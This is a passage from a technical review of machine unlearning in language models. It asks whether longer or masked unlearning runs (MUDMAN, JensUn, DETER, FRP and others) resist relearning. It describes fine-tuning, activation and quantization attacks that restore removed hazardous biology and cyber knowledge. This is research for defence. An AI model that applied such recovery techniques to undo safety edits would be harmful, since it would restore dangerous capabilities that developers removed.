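| PDU | 52% | 84% | 32 |

Ascent and NPO show no sign of anything beyond general damage. For the other four methods, forget accuracy lagged well behind, whereas at 0.000005 the gap had been close to zero for all of them. Stronger unlearning with these methods seems to have made the forget set itself harder to recover.

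This is the best evidence in the study that taking unlearning further can deepen an edit, but these four methods damaged the model too much for practical use. Before relearning, retain accuracy was between 5 and 18, down from 65.5.

Part of the original accuracy score of 78.9 must reflect general ability, because any competent language model can predict much of an abstract or code file it has never seen. Consistent with this, fine-tuning a collapsed model on unrelated text raised its forget accuracy from zero to 65.7. Testing a model retrained without the forget set would show how much of the score depends on having trained on it.

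Relearning on the forget set can also teach the model the content again. Several relearned models scored higher than the original. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's representations. A simpler explanation is that the models had just trained on the text used to test them. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining on some of the facts and testing on the others.

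### Relearning that is too small or too harsh

Xu and colleagues tested how much the relearning budget matters by fine-tuning the same collapsed Yi-6B model on different amounts of data, measured relative to the size of the forget set.

| Amount of relearning data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
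| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Enough retain data reverses nearly all of the forgetting, but a test with a tenth as much would make it look irreversible. Hu and colleagues saw a similarly steep rise in recovery in a synthetic experiment, where a model relearned text containing only one of a pair of names and then had to recover the other. For the most strongly linked pair, the success rate rose from 8 percent after 7 relearning steps to 100 percent after 17.

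Testing with a fixed amount of relearning therefore favors large edits. Suppose one pass of relearning can move the weights back by two units. That reverses an edit of one unit but leaves eight units of an edit of ten. Five passes would reverse both. The larger edit is deeper by the definition used here, since it takes more relearning to undo. But an attacker who holds the weights can easily run five passes, so the developer may have gained very little.

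More relearning is not always a stronger test. In the TOFU experiment by Hu and colleagues, recovery fell at every checkpoint once relearning went beyond 40 steps. By 48 steps, the model that had recovered the title *Le Petit Sultan* answered "Promise by the River Algiers", which echoes the title in the question. Yoon and colleagues found the same problem in BLUR, a benchmark that compares relearning data by its relevance to the forget set. BLUR scored each model after one epoch, which gave larger datasets more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared.

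In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, relearning itself appears to have damaged some models. After six unlearning requests at a learning rate of 0.00003, a model unlearned by gradient ascent with cross-entropy on the retain set was nearly intact, with a forget accuracy of 77.0 and a GSM8K score of 37.8. Fine-tuning it on the forget set lowered these to 61.6 and 7.3. Under NPO, relearning lowered the GSM8K score from 24.7 to 2.0. It did no such harm to the Yi-6B models unlearned at lower rates. Xu and colleagues give no separate learning rate for relearning, and this pattern would be expected if they used the same rate as for unlearning. In that case, some of the poor recovery at 0.00003 was caused by the relearning test rather than by the unlearning edit.

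### Sixty-four public checkpoints

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to settling whether longer unlearning is harder to reverse in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, although that was not their aim. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each run. They tuned the runs so that the model would forget gradually, then attacked every checkpoint with prompts, changes to activations and fine-tuning.

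Che and colleagues pooled the checkpoints in scatter plots to learn whether the results of one kind of attack predict those of another. They report fine-tuning results separately only for each method's best checkpoint, judged by a score that rises with forgetting and falls with lost utility, so the published results have no curve of recovery against run length. The methods also don't include plain ascent or NPO. But all 64 checkpoints are public, so anyone could draw that curve for the eight methods without repeating the unlearning.

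The selected checkpoints did not resist attacks well. Circuit Breakers, which had the best score, had cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 0.70 to 0.26, but the strongest attack on its activations or weights brought accuracy back to 0.66. A single fine-tuning step on a batch of 64 text samples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Comparing the selected GradDiff and TAR models helps to separate damage to the model from the depth of the edit. TAR trains the model against a simulated fine-tuning attacker. Both methods ruined the model's fluency, with scores of 0.13 for GradDiff and 0.12 for TAR on a test of open-ended answers where the original scored 0.78. Their MMLU accuracy was also similar, at 0.52 and 0.54. Yet the strongest attack raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to 0.67 for GradDiff and only 0.36 for TAR. Broken fluency alone evidently does not stop a model from relearning,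 so something else about TAR's training must have helped. Che and colleagues nevertheless call TAR's robustness unremarkable, because a model with such poor fluency is of little use.

### What a fair test needs

An experiment on run length should vary nothing else. It should use one method, one forget set and one learning rate, and save checkpoints well past the point where a practitioner would stop. A constant learning rate would help, because many schedules lower the rate toward the end, so the last hundred steps change the model less than the first hundred.

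The relearning half of the experiment needs at least as much care:

- Measure utility at every checkpoint before relearning, including fluency, and compare recovery among checkpoints where it has held.
- Relearn one part of the forget set and score another, as Deeb and Roger do.
- Put the original model and, where one exists, the retrained reference through the same relearning.
- Teach each checkpoint some new facts that nobody unlearned. If it learns those slowly too, slow relearning of the forget set is no sign of deep forgetting.
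- Try several learning rates, amounts and kinds of data, and report the best recovery at any step.

The closest test so far of whether longer unlearning is harder to reverse is by Singh and colleagues, who compared 200 and 400 training steps, changed nothing else, and tracked the quality of general answers. They tested only two run lengths, but the extra steps made JensUn's edit more durable with no loss in answer quality, which is hard to explain by damage to the model.

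### Are later updates less durable?

Disruption limits may explain why RepSelect's developers found longer runs less robust, despite the evidence that later checkpoints resist relearning. Their short and long runs ended at the same disruption limit, whereas Hu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues set no such limit, so their stronger runs could do more damage. Spreading a fixed amount of disruption over more epochs could make an edit less durable, even if adding more disruption makes recovery harder.

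Some results from repeated requests even support the view that later forgetting is reversible. When Xu and colleagues raised the learning rate for ascent from 0.000003 to 0.000005, forget accuracy before relearning fell from 16.8 to 9.1, but relearning returned it to about 80 in both cases, so the additional forgetting did not make unlearning harder to reverse. Accuracy did not recover at a learning rate of 0.00003, but this does not contradict Sondej and Yang's two-phase rule, which only sets an upper limit on recovery.

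A real conflict arises only when later steps deepen an edit without reducing utility. This happened in JensUn's second 200 steps and with RepSelect, which improved under a slightly looser utility limit. For plain ascent and NPO, none of these experiments shows recovery falling while utility stays intact.

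## Whether unlearning can continue while utility is protected

Plain gradient ascent and NPO tend to damage a model too early to show what a longer run would do to the content being unlearned. Protected methods filter, mask or counterbalance the updates to preserve utility while the run continues. If the content is still easy to recover after a long protected run, something other than the utility limit kept the edit shallow.

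Most methods protect utility by training on a retain set, which is meant to restore abilities that each unlearning update may have harmed. This training can also bring back the forgotten content, as it did in the Circuit Breakers run on WMDP-Cyber. Other methods, such as CIR and RepSelect, prevent some of the harm by removing directions that many facts share from each update before applying it.

### Disruption masking

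MUDMAN, from the same lead researcher as CIR and RepSelect, filters updates one weight at a time. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, argue that pretraining leaves a model's weights close to their best values, so needless changes probably do harm that takes a lot of computation to repair. Their rule, disruption masking, is

g(final) = g_u if sign(g_u) = sign(g_r), and 0 otherwise

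where g_u is the gradient of the unlearning loss for one weight and g_r is the gradient of the retain loss for the same weight. Training moves a weight against its gradient. If the signs match, the move that promotes forgetting also lowers the retain loss. Here is an invented example with four weights.

| Weight | g_u | g_r | Signs match | Gradient kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.4 |
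| 2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | No | 0 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | Yes | −0.1 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the unmasked step lowers the unlearning loss by about 0.046 but raises the retain loss by 0.013. The masked step lowers the unlearning loss by 0.017, or 37 percent as much, and lowers the retain loss by 0.006. A step at right angles to the retain gradient, like the one in HAMU's stopping rule, would keep 80 percent of the unmasked step's reduction in unlearning loss and leave the retain loss unchanged. Masking loses more forgetting per step because it does not let a benefit at one weight offset harm at another.

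MUDMAN takes the sign of g_r from a running average of recent retain gradients to avoid relying on a single batch. But if raising a weight hurts predictions on some texts and helps on others, the effects cancel in the average and the weight looks safe to change. Adding up absolute values avoids this but also blocks helpful changes, and it did worse in tests than the simple mask. The signs agree for about half of the weights. When Sondej and colleagues searched over the fraction of weights to update, the result was also about half.

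MUDMAN does not rely on prevention alone. It also takes an ordinary training step on the retain set in every loop.

### Dormant circuits

The earlier toy model, in which 200 answers share one switch, helps explain why extra unlearning steps might achieve nothing. The gradient for each answer's own association is proportional to the switch's value. Once unlearning sets the switch to zero, the associations get no gradient, and further steps would leave them intact as long as the switch stays at zero. The switch itself still has a gradient, so an attacker's fine-tuning can turn it back on.

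Sondej and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in real networks. In their hypothesis, ordinary unlearning makes the circuits behind a capability dormant, and backpropagation cannot locate a circuit that no longer affects the output. They therefore train a copy of the model, called the adversary, on the forget set to reactivate those circuits. They compute the unlearning gradient on the adversary and apply it to the main model. The technique comes from meta-learning, and TAR uses a version of it. MUDMAN works as follows:

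1. Every few loops, replace the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model.
2. Compute the retain gradient on the main model, add it to the running average and take a retain step.
3. Train the adversary for one step on a batch from the forget set.
4. Compute the unlearning gradient on the adversary with the same batch.
5. Scale this gradient to a fixed length, mask it and apply it to the main model.

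Nobody looked inside the networks for dormant circuits. The closest evidence comes from a variant without an adversary. It computed the unlearning gradient once, on the original model, and kept applying it through the mask. This variant did about as well as the full method early in unlearning but fell behind later, apparently because the stored gradient was out of date. This fits the hypothesis, since a gradient computed while the circuits are active should still reach them. But the adversary brought no benefit when the forget set was advice on cruelty to animals.

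MUDMAN trains only the first layer of each MLP block, which can switch individual neurons off. Sondej and colleagues suggest that an inactive neuron resists relearning because neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights receive a gradient. This part of the account fits less well, because by that reasoning dormant circuits should be safe from an attacker too. After plain gradient ascent, the attacker's first gradient on the same text is the ascent gradient with its sign reversed, so the two are nonzero for the same weights. An inactive neuron can hide content from unlearning and still be recoverable only if the attacker can reactivate it through some other weight, such as the switch in the toy model.

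Gradients also shrank late in unlearning, which slowed it down, so MUDMAN scales every unlearning gradient to the same length before masking. In a test on the smallest model, the loss on the forget set after relearning was 8.51 with this scaling and 4.80 without it (higher means less recovery). Scaling also removes much of the natural slowdown that makes a loss such as NPO safer, so the mask and the retain steps have to do more to protect utility.

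### MUDMAN's results

Sondej and colleagues tested models with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion parameters. One forget set was Python code, with encyclopedia text as the retain set, and the other was text on molecular biology. They rejected any run whose retain loss rose more than 0.05 above its starting value, a rise that lowers the probability of a typical token by about 5 percent. In the earlier example, CIR's limit was a rise of only 0.0025, a twentieth as much.

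For the billion-parameter Llama model, they also measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio. They allowed accuracy on MMLU, excluding biology and health questions, to fall by at most one percentage point. If the retain loss rose by more than 0.05, they paused unlearning until retain training brought it back down, then resumed. They rejected a run only if the rise exceeded 0.1.

MUDMAN beat TAR in every setting, with an overall gain of 40 percent according to Sondej and colleagues. They tested TAR without its initial stage, which scrambles the model's representations, so the full version of TAR might have done better. Removing the mask hurt MUDMAN most, and the mask accounted for most of its lead over TAR. Removing the adversary or the scaling clearly hurt MUDMAN on WMDP-Bio but made no significant difference in some other settings.

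Because all versions had the same limits, the mask evidently allowed more lasting forgetting for a given loss of utility. The experiment does not show whether a longer run would have unlearned more deeply, because each search fixed the amount of computation. At five forward or backward passes per loop, the WMDP-Bio runs lasted only about 96 loops.

The relearning test was also limited because it could not separate what the model had kept from how quickly it relearned the material. It used the same kind of text as the forget set and one fixed learning rate for each task. A control model without unlearning scored 43.5 percent on WMDP-Bio after the same relearning. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing removal from slower recovery would require a test like Deeb and Roger's.

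### Ascent restricted to selected weights

Xu and colleagues saw the ideal regime, irreversible forgetting with little other damage, in a special test that used a different mask. For 50 unlearning requests, they combined gradient ascent, cross-entropy on the retain set, and WAGLE, a method that updates only the weights it rates as most influential. The Yi-6B model in the second row was trained at twice the learning rate of the one in the first.

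| Model | Relearning data | Forget accuracy: original → unlearned → relearned | Retain accuracy: original → unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | Half of the retain set | 78.9 → 37.8 → 46.9 | 65.5 → 55.9 → 58.3 |
| Yi-6B | Unrelated text | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unrelated text | 78.3 → 48.5 → 53.2 | 63.0 → 56.5 → 59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Unrelated text | 76.4 → 42.6 → 49.8 | 63.5 → 53.5 → 56.2 |

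Relearning restored 7 to 22 percent of the lost forget-set accuracy. The edit also seems to have been selective. In the second run, activations moved about three times as far on forget-set inputs as on retain-set inputs. Plain ascent at its highest learning rate moved both by nearly the same distance.

The mask probably helped the model stay usable through a long run. Without it, ascent with cross-entropy, at a learning rate between those of the two Yi-6B runs, cut retain accuracy to 2.3 after 100 requests. However, that run had twice as many requests, and there was no matching run without the mask.

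"Non-catastrophic" is a generous description of the result, because the models lost 10 to 22 percent of their retain accuracy, while Deeb and Roger allowed a loss of 5 percent.

The evidence that the forgetting is irreversible is even weaker. Xu and colleagues restricted the relearning data because even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance in their main experiments. They did not try forget-set data on the WAGLE models. In the first run, the attack trained on retain data but regained only 2.4 of the 9.6 points of lost retain accuracy, so it was too weak to show that the forgotten content is gone.

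### JensUn's bounded loss

JensUn, whose results after 200 and 400 steps appeared earlier, limits the damage through the loss itself. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea", and measures the distance from that answer by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2

Here P is the model's distribution over the next token, and Q puts all probability on the refusal token. The divergence lies between zero and log 2, so the loss cannot fall without limit, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. The retain term uses the same divergence to keep the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

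A loss that trains toward a refusal with the KL divergence alone also has a floor, and the difference lies in how each loss begins. If q is the current probability of the refusal token, Singh and colleagues prove that the total size of the push on the logits is

KL: 2(1 − q)

JSD: q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q)

| Probability of the refusal token | Push under KL | Push under JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
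| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

At the first step, the model still matches the original, so the retain term has no gradient in either method. The forget term's gradient is already almost at full strength under KL, whereas under JSD it starts small, which leaves time for the retain term's gradient to grow as the model begins to change.

JensUn still causes some damage early in a run, but the model later recovers. In a run on the 100 historical facts, the retain loss rose from zero to about 0.2 over the first 50 steps and retain accuracy dropped. Forget accuracy reached zero by step 100, but retain accuracy returned to its original level only around step 175. Stopping as soon as the model had forgotten the facts would have left it less useful. A strict utility limit might have ended the run during the early drop, before the model could recover.

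Quantizing the 400-step model to 8 or 4 bits also brought back none of the facts. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues made a model forget 20 facts about the Salem witch trials and then fine-tuned it on 10 of them for 1,000 steps. It answered only one of the other 10 correctly. They did not report the same test for other methods.

The 200-step and 400-step runs differ in learning rate as well as length. The rate rises over the first tenth of each run and then declines, so the 400-step run spends more steps at high rates, and its final model is not a later checkpoint of the 200-step run. Further training of the finished 200-step model at its final, low rate might gain less than a full 400-step run.

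More training also helped less on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people. When Singh and colleagues doubled JensUn's training from 5 to 10 epochs, forget accuracy fell from 16.3 to 14.3 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions and stayed at 6.1 percent on ordinary ones. Retain accuracy fell from 40.8 to 34.0 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions and from 42.4 to 40.0 percent on ordinary ones, although the quality of general answers held steady. They did not retrain these models to see whether the forgotten knowledge returned, so the extra epochs may have deepened the edit in a way that forget scores don't measure.

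### Gradient ascent during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved gradient ascent into pretraining. They removed the 20 percent of the corpus most concerned with medicine and trained models from scratch on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents. They used no separate retain term, because ordinary pretraining repaired the damage between ascent steps.

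Under this arrangement, ascent can continue for much longer than usual. Ascent on a finished model can cause collapse within 60 steps, but the largest model here, with 1.03 billion parameters, must have gone through about 1,260, given the batch size and 20 training tokens per parameter. Its loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than that of a model trained on the full corpus.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted how many tokens it needed to match the model trained on the full corpus at predicting such papers. The table gives the counts in millions.

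| Model parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

A model trained on the filtered corpus is close to a retrained reference. At the largest size, acquiring medical knowledge took about 20 times as much training after ascent as it did from that reference, a larger barrier than retraining can provide. The barrier is still low in absolute terms, at 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01 percent of the number used in pretraining. Its growth with model size may also be partly due to the number of ascent steps, since the smallest model had only about 140.

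Glarou and Jaggi also varied when ascent began, keeping the number of ascent steps fixed and the general loss roughly equal. Starting later made the model more resistant to fine-tuning. In the 521-million-parameter model, fine-tuning took 16.0 times as much compute as it did after filtering alone when ascent began 60 percent of the way through pretraining, and 13.5 times as much when ascent began at the start. But the early start did less damage to biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep. They suggest that a network early in training has not yet separated medical features from features that other subjects need, and that larger models separate them sooner.

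Two further tests varied the strength of ascent. The first stopped ascent on a token once its probability fell below that of a uniform guess. At 113 million parameters, this gave less resistance than ascent without a floor at the same general loss, so a stopping rule for individual tokens made the edit shallower. In the second, Glarou and Jaggi raised the learning rate of the ascent steps. Resistance first grew with little increase in general loss, then leveled off while general loss kept rising.

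The optimizer also affected how well pretraining could protect the model. Optimizers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for pretraining and ascent. When the two shared their averages in a 224-million-parameter model, the loss on biology rose by 54.1 instead of 2.0. Forgetting looked much stronger before fine-tuning, with the loss on medical text rising by 25.2 instead of 8.1, but the model needed less fine-tuning to recover, 2.5 times as much as filtering alone instead of 3.4 times.

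### Durable forgetting and longer suppression

Methods that use retain training have produced both durable and shallow forgetting, so retain training alone cannot explain the difference. KL-Div and RMU both used it, and doubling their steps hardly changed utility or recovery. Singh and colleagues also tried an NPO variant designed to resist relearning, which did worse. After 400 steps its win rate was 0.1, and fine-tuning raised the share of facts the model could recall from 15 to 58 percent. JensUn and DETER also used ordinary or retain-set training to repair damage, but their forgetting became much harder to reverse.

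Filtering updates looks promising, but the tests were less demanding. MUDMAN's mask reduced recovery within a fixed utility limit, but the WAGLE runs were not tested against an attack with forget-set data. Only JensUn has shown that a longer run on a finished model can reduce recovery without lowering utility, and only for 100 facts in one model. Gradient ascent produced durable forgetting in DETER, but developers can use that method only before pretraining ends.

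## Whether other selection measures would pick a deeper edit

If practitioners get shallow edits because they choose models by forget score, choosing by how little forgotten knowledge a model recovers should give deeper ones. Several groups have tried this or proposed proxies that need less compute.

### Choosing by the score after relearning

The RepSelect experiments test this idea fairly directly, because Sondej and colleagues tuned even the baselines by their scores after relearning, under the same KL limit. The baselines' edits on Llama-3.1-8B were still weak or easy to reverse.

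A search can only pick from the edits that its training runs produce. Under this limit, the baselines' runs apparently produced no deep edits, so a forget metric that ignores recovery cannot be the only reason for shallow edits. The same kind of search found much deeper edits with RepSelect.

The test covers only part of the selection argument. Each trial ran unlearning for up to ten epochs but applied relearning only to the last checkpoint within the KL limit, so the search compared settings but not stopping points. With thirty trials, the search could also have missed good settings. The later sweep of looser limits helped the baselines little, but it reused settings tuned for the strict limit.

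To test prompting attacks, Sondej and colleagues ran a separate search of five trials, this time minimizing the answer probability after five worked examples. NPO's score on WMDP-Bio still returned to about the original model's level in this search, so even selecting against that exact attack did not find an NPO model that withstood it. Earlier, while developing MUDMAN, they had run hundreds of small experiments on methods ranging from direct weight edits to blocking updates during relearning. Almost all of these methods raised the loss on the forget set, but relearning typically undid this immediately.

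The selection measure matters when deeper edits exist. Xiao and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every epoch up to a shared limit on WikiText loss and put each one through relearning. They then compared checkpoints from two methods, one with MCU and one without, that had nearly the same forget accuracy and similar WikiText loss. The checkpoints with MCU recovered less, but a practitioner could not have used forget accuracy or WikiText loss to decide which to keep.

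The result also depends on the attack. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), a different group from the designers of HAMU, applied several relearning attacks to the same unlearned models. They measured extraction strength, which is one minus the smallest share of an answer that a tester must supply for the model to complete the rest exactly. A score of 1 means the model needs no help. The table gives their results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Forget10. FRP, their own method, zeroes the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.

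| Relearning data and length | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Retain set, 1 epoch | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Forget set, 1 epoch | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Both, 1 epoch at half the learning rate | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Both, 1 epoch | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Both, 10 epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

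RMU looks like the deepest of the three edits after relearning on either set alone, but it is the shallowest after one epoch on both sets at the full learning rate. A practitioner who selected a model by relearning on only one set would therefore choose the one that is easiest to reverse with both. FRP's lead also calls for some caution, because its utility before relearning was only 0.405, compared with 0.581 for RMU.

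### Comparing models at equal utility

A comparison between a strongly unlearned, damaged model and a weakly unlearned, healthy one has no obvious winner. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, dealt with this by mixing the weights of the original and unlearned models:

θ(mixed) = (1 − α) · θ(original) + α · θ(unlearned)

At α = 0 the mixture is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the unlearned one. The evaluation uses the largest α at which the mixture keeps a set share of the original model's extraction strength on retained data, then compares methods by extraction strength on the forget set. The scores changed smoothly with α. Tuning each method's settings to reach the same utility was harder, because small changes could greatly alter a model's behavior.

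The table shows forget-set extraction strength after mixing, for Llama-2-7B on TOFU. Lower scores mean more forgetting.

| Method | Forget01 | Forget05 | Forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Ascent + KL | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Before mixing, plain ascent had brought extraction strength close to zero on both the forget set and retained data. Once Wang and colleagues mixed in enough of the original model to restore extraction strength on retained data, most of the forgetting on Forget05 disappeared. GradDiff and ascent with a KL term did better than their reputations suggest, while NPO did worse on two of the three tasks. The match in utility was only approximate, since the Forget05 mixtures scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on retained data,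 against 0.83 for the original model.

Wang and colleagues also tried a shorter run of ascent with a KL term before mixing. On Forget05, this lowered the forget score from 0.095 to 0.023 and raised the retain score from 0.72 to 0.79. The forget score also improved on Forget10, from 0.28 to 0.22, but worsened on Forget01, from 0.05 to 0.10, where the retain score was higher. At roughly equal utility, a shorter run can therefore give a better forget score than a longer one.

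This does not make the shorter run's edit deeper. Mixing can itself make an edit shallower, since a mixture with α = 0.3 is only 30 percent as far from the original weights as the unlearned model is. Quantization would undo more of such an edit, by the rounding arithmetic given earlier. To compare depth, a practitioner would have to run relearning tests on the mixtures.

Chen and colleagues matched utility without mixing, by running RMU and FRP at several strengths and comparing models with about the same utility. The table shows how much one epoch of relearning on both sets raised extraction strength for the one-billion-parameter model. A dash means that no RMU model had the right utility.

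| Utility | RMU, Forget05 | FRP, Forget05 | RMU, Forget10 | FRP, Forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.52 | 0.279 | 0.086 | 0.304 | 0.156 |
| About 0.45 | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.228 | 0.075 |
| About 0.38 | 0.257 | 0.053 | – | 0.058 |

FRP recovered less than RMU at every level of utility. But within each method, stronger settings reduced both recovery and utility, consistent with the selection argument's third premise. The effect was slight for RMU on Forget05 and large for FRP on Forget10.

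A finer sweep of FRP on Forget10 shows the same trade-off between robustness and utility. As the share of pruned MLP weights rose from 0.5 to 10 percent, extraction strength after relearning on the retain set fell from 0.219 to 0.064, while utility before relearning fell from 0.544 to 0.143. Chen and colleagues chose 3 percent, the smallest share at which the forget score before relearning roughly matched the retrained reference's. They advise others to prune only until they reach their target level of forgetting, because any further gain in robustness lowers utility. This is the rule described in the fourth premise, and it excluded the deeper edits that larger shares produced in this sweep.

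### Metrics that hold up after relearning

An ordinary forget metric would be good enough for selection if it reflected what an attacker could recover. *OpenUnlearning* tests 12 metrics for this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and Forget10. Faithfulness measures how well a metric separates 30 models trained on the forget-set facts from 30 trained without them. The threshold below which a model counts as unlearned comes from the same 60 models.

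The robustness tests draw on roughly 400 models unlearned by eight methods. They exclude any model that lost more than 20 percent of its utility or failed the metric's threshold, because no practitioner would use it. The tests then relearn the remaining models on the forget set, or quantize them to 4 bits, and compute

R = min( rise in the reference's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, 1 )

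Q = min( score before quantization / score after quantization, 1 )

The paper's notation for Q appears to swap before and after, which would give a metric a better score for rising. If relearning raises the reference model's score by 0.1 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, R is 0.2. An R of 1 means the unlearned model relearned no faster than a model that had never seen the data.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Relearning (R) | Quantization (Q) |
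|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Share of tokens predicted correctly | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Overlap with the true answer (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Extraction strength performed best overall, as it had in the attacks that Wang and colleagues ran. The truth ratio, which underlies TOFU's forget quality, detected knowledge best but was among the worst measures after relearning. Selecting by extraction strength should therefore be somewhat safer than selecting by forget quality.

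A low R can mean that the metric is poor or that the models hid the content. Wang and colleagues note that these are hard to tell apart, and they tried to reduce the problem by pooling results across models and methods. Another limitation is that the filters exclude models that lost more than 20 percent of their utility, which matter most to the selection argument. If those models recovered less than the accepted ones without having collapsed, the utility limit would have excluded deeper edits. *OpenUnlearning* comes with more than 450 public checkpoints, so other researchers could make that comparison.

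The choice of metrics also affects which method looks best. *OpenUnlearning* ranked eight methods by memorization, privacy and utility, but did not include a relearning test. SimNPO came first with 0.53, RMU second with 0.52, and NPO scored 0.15. When Chen and colleagues relearned a different set of models on both the forget and retain sets for the same task, extraction strength rose from 0.056 to 0.701 for RMU and from 0.096 to 0.396 for NPO. They used default settings, while *OpenUnlearning* tuned each method, but a gap this large suggests that RMU ranked high partly because relearning was not tested.

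### Distance from the original weights

Relearning every candidate is slow, so researchers have looked for measures that predict recovery without an attack. The answer margin and the mean activation distance, both covered earlier, are two of these. Another is the distance between the original and unlearned weights:

distance = √( sum over all weights of (unlearned weight − original weight)² )

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues proposed this measure in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) after experiments on small image classifiers. They had a model forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Several methods lowered accuracy on these pictures to around 50 percent, close to the retrained reference, but fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised accuracy back to nearly 100 percent. The reference stayed near 50 percent after the same fine-tuning.

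The methods that best resisted relearning had generally moved furthest from the original weights. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed two methods to increase that distance. Both train on the retain set, but one first adds random noise to every weight, and the other directly rewards distance during training. They resisted relearning much better than the existing methods, but again with a loss of utility, since their test accuracy was among the lowest.

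Siddiqui and colleagues also tested linear mode connectivity, which measures accuracy along the same straight line between two models that weight mixing uses. The models are connected if accuracy stays high along the whole line, and a barrier separates them if it drops in the middle. The retrained reference lay behind a barrier, while most of the easily reversed models they examined did not. However, a method designed to create a barrier resisted reversal less well than the two that increased distance, so they consider distance the more reliable predictor.

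The barrier measure did not carry over to language models. When Chen and colleagues computed it on TOFU, it was zero for all 42 healthy models unlearned by GradDiff, NPO, RMU or FRP. It could not rank these models, although their recovery differed widely.

### Which weights the edit changes

Chen and colleagues object that distance doesn't account for which weights moved. They added random noise to the MLP weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, without any unlearning. The noisy model's distance from the original was 404, close to FRP's 443. Its accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 percent, and fell slightly further after training on the retain set. The model would look deeply edited if judged by distance or by the change after relearning, although it had lost almost no accuracy that relearning could recover.

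This control is harsher than the method Siddiqui and colleagues proposed, which repairs the noisy model with retain training. A forget threshold would also have rejected the noisy model. But the control shows that distance cannot be the only selection measure.

The alternative from Chen and colleagues, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), asks whether an edit falls on the weights that matter most for the forget set. Each weight multiplies a signal from one input channel. If W is the weight's original value and x(f) and x(r) are the average strengths of its channel on forget-set and retain-set text, its two importance scores are

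F = |W| · x(f)/x(r),  R = |W| · x(r)/x(f)

A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. With D as the list of squared weight changes, the measure is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

In an invented model with two weights of size 1, the first weight has a channel strength of 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second has the reverse, so F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4). Moving only the first weight by 1 gives a distance of 1 and a FRAG of about 0.94. Moving both weights by 1 increases the distance to 1.41 but reduces FRAG to zero.

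A weight's gradient scales with the strength of its input channel, so fine-tuning on retain-set text hardly changes a weight whose channel is barely active on that text. An edit to such a weight should therefore survive relearning on the retain set. This reasoning weakens if the attacker also has forget-set data, which activates those channels again.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless tested the prediction with relearning on both sets. Across 30 healthy checkpoints, the rank correlation with the rise in extraction strength was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. A negative correlation is expected, since a high score should mean little recovery. Without FRP, which follows the same principle as the measure, they report correlations of −0.74 and −0.10.

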